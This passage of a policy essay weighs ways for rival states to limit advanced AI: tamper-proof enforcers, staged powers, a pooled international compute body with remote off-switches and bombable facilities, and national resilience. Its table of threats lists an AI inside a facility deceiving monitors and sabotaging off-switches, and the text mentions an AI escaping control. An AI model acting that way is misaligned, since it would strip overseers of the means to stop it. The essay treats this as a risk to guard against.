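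In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. To trust the builder, rivals would have to be certain that nobody could remove this limit, and that the builder had few other weapons and was not making more. The shields would also have to be very hard to fool, because the builder might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and a rival might conceal a real attack to keep them locked. During negotiations, each side would have a reason to favour rules that it secretly knew how to cheat.

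A geographical limit would be easier to check. A missile that disables itself on entering the rival's airspace needs only data on its own position. But neither kind of limit suits enforcement in advance, because the system has to act before anyone attacks, often inside the rival's territory. It would have to recognise preparations for a forbidden act, which is harder than recognising an incoming missile and gives a dishonest operator more room to cheat.

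Automatic degradation would punish a builder that struck first. Sensors that detected an American first strike might, for example, cut off the power to crucial American military data centres. The device would resemble the Soviet Dead Hand, except that it would target its owner. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a milder version. If any participant complained, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

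The builder would accept the trigger only if it were almost impossible to forge, because otherwise a rival could disarm the builder by faking evidence of a first strike. An override would protect against false alarms, but a dishonest builder could use it to escape punishment. The builder might also train new AIs that lacked the switch. The switch could be set to trigger in that case too, but this would bring back the dangers of fixing an AI's rules for all its successors.

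### Guarantees before the guarantor exists

Building an enforcer is so dangerous because rivals have to trust the builder, but a finished enforcer could remove that need. If it answered to neither side and could punish any breach, it could guarantee each state's share permanently. However, rivals have to decide whether to attack while it is unfinished, when its guarantee is still only another promise by the builder.

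The two states could try to escape this circle by building the system together. Each could make some of the essential parts, so that neither could finish alone and neither had to guess what the other was doing. But their engineers would learn how the whole system worked, and one state might secretly complete its own version. If the other state needed three months to notice and six more to respond, it could act in time against a project that took a year, but not against one that AI had shortened to six months. The partners would also need to agree on the rules first, which the United States and the Soviet Union could not do in 1946. And other countries might fear an enforcer built by two great powers more than one built by a single power.

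Giving the system its powers in stages protects against a dishonest builder only if the penalty for misuse grows with those powers. Suppose full power would be worth 100 to a dishonest builder, the rest of the world can threaten a penalty of 20, and the builder receives its powers in ten equal steps. Each step adds only 10, but the builder can wait and misuse everything it has received so far. The penalty deters it for the first two steps, but by the third, misuse is worth 30 and the penalty no longer works. The penalty might grow if the rival received matching powers at every step. Staging would also reveal honest mistakes while people could still correct them, but it would not reveal a builder that was waiting for the last step.

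It might be better to start with an enforcer too weak to conquer anyone but strong enough to uphold one promise. For example, it might control off-switches in both countries' largest data centres and use them if either country began building a stronger enforcer without the other's consent. MacAskill's suggestion that two countries align their military AIs with a treaty is a more powerful version of the same idea. If each enforcer could punish cheating by more than a country stood to gain from it, the two countries might build progressively stronger enforcers without having to trust each other much.

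They could not protect the final step this way, because once a system can overpower everyone acting together, nobody outside it can impose a penalty. The rival would have to rely entirely on what it could verify about the machine and about whoever could change its instructions. Weaker versions would give both sides time to develop better verification, which is probably the strongest reason to begin with them.

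### An off-switch for every state

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would avoid the final step by leaving every state able to stop the system. It builds on mutual assured AI malfunction, the sabotage standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict. An international body would gather most of the world's most advanced computing power in a few closely monitored facilities and develop AI there for its members.

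The body would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled key industries of countries that had recently been at war. Like the Community, it would have a strong executive, a council of governments to restrain the executive and a parliament that could dismiss it. The body could punish a state by cutting off its access to the best AI models and, in serious cases, to computing power. Heavier penalties would need broader support. The body itself could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and developing defences.

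The members would keep two ways of stopping the body. A minority of them, about 30% in the proposal's example, could switch off its computers remotely. In an extreme case, a single state could bomb a facility, so the facilities would stand far from cities. These options give a worried state good reason not to attack early, because it expects to be able to act later. Unlike a permanent enforcer, the body could neither overpower all its members together nor resist removal.

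Several parties could still seize the system or paralyse it:

| Party | What it could do | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The body's executive or staff | Secretly use the AIs to gain power | Monitors, off-switches and bombing, if they still work |
| The country that hosts a facility | Send in troops and take the computers | Switching them off or bombing them |
| A bloc with 30% of the votes | Switch the system off until others make concessions | A higher threshold, which would weaken the check on the executive |
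| One state with long-range missiles | Destroy a facility because of a false or invented alarm | Fear of retaliation |
| An AI inside a facility | Deceive the monitors and sabotage the off-switches | Weapons and switches that it cannot reach |

The executive is probably the greatest danger, because the body may use its AIs to develop defences. A very good defence against missiles and hacking would also protect the body's own computers from the states that are meant to be able to destroy them. The members would have to deliberately keep the facilities vulnerable while everything else became better protected.

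That vulnerability also creates a risk. If nine states could each bomb a facility, and each had an independent 1% chance per year of doing so without good reason, the chance of at least one such attack in a decade would be about 60%. Having several facilities could limit the damage, but the world would still depend on the judgement of whichever of those governments was most easily alarmed.

Founding the body might be more dangerous than running it. Under the proposal, European states would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI project might lead them to intervene. If milder steps failed, they might eventually fire missiles at data centres. The proposal's author hopes this pressure would persuade the United States and others to join, but is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. The author calls the announcement a warning, not a threat, but the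 United States might still see it as a threat. The Coal and Steel Community took a little over two years to go from a proposal to working institutions, but its members did not use military threats against one another to create it.

### Resilience in place of trust

A state that could survive whatever its rival did would need to trust that rival less. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" on this basis. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its society much harder to disrupt. It would disperse, hide and defend its data centres, and better protect its power supplies and other infrastructure.

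Mazarr accepts that the promises alone would not be enough. In the one-off version of Root's model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, yet the two countries sabotage each other anyway. Mazarr relies more on the ability to retaliate. He argues that nuclear peace in the Cold War came from each side knowing that the other could strike back, and that a standing threat to attack AI projects reverses this logic.

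His argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country can gain absolute dominance all at once. He expects the more immediate dangers to be separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI escaping control. If progress is much more sudden, a country may not have time to build the defences he recommends.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend that the United States protect its AI industry from disruption and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a selfish reason for resilience. A country's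 long-run gain from AI is the benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that copes well with failures may gain more than one that merely develops the best systems.

Resilience has a large practical advantage, because a country can start on it without anyone's permission. It also removes some of the reasons for a preventive war, since a state that expects to keep a secure means of retaliation has less to fear from a rival's progress. But hiding and dispersing data centres makes them harder to inspect, and a nervous rival may see it as preparation for a secret project. A country also could not do this with the same computers it used for the Multi-Sovereign strategy, which would put the most important computers in a few known places and leave them open to attack.

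Resilience would also make a permanent enforcer harder to build, because a country able to withstand any attack could refuse the enforcer's orders too. That is an acceptable drawback if a society can survive most of the dangers. A resilient country could recover from a cyberattack or contain an engineered disease, but it could not recover from a weapon that killed everyone, and it would still depend on all other countries to stop their citizens from building one.
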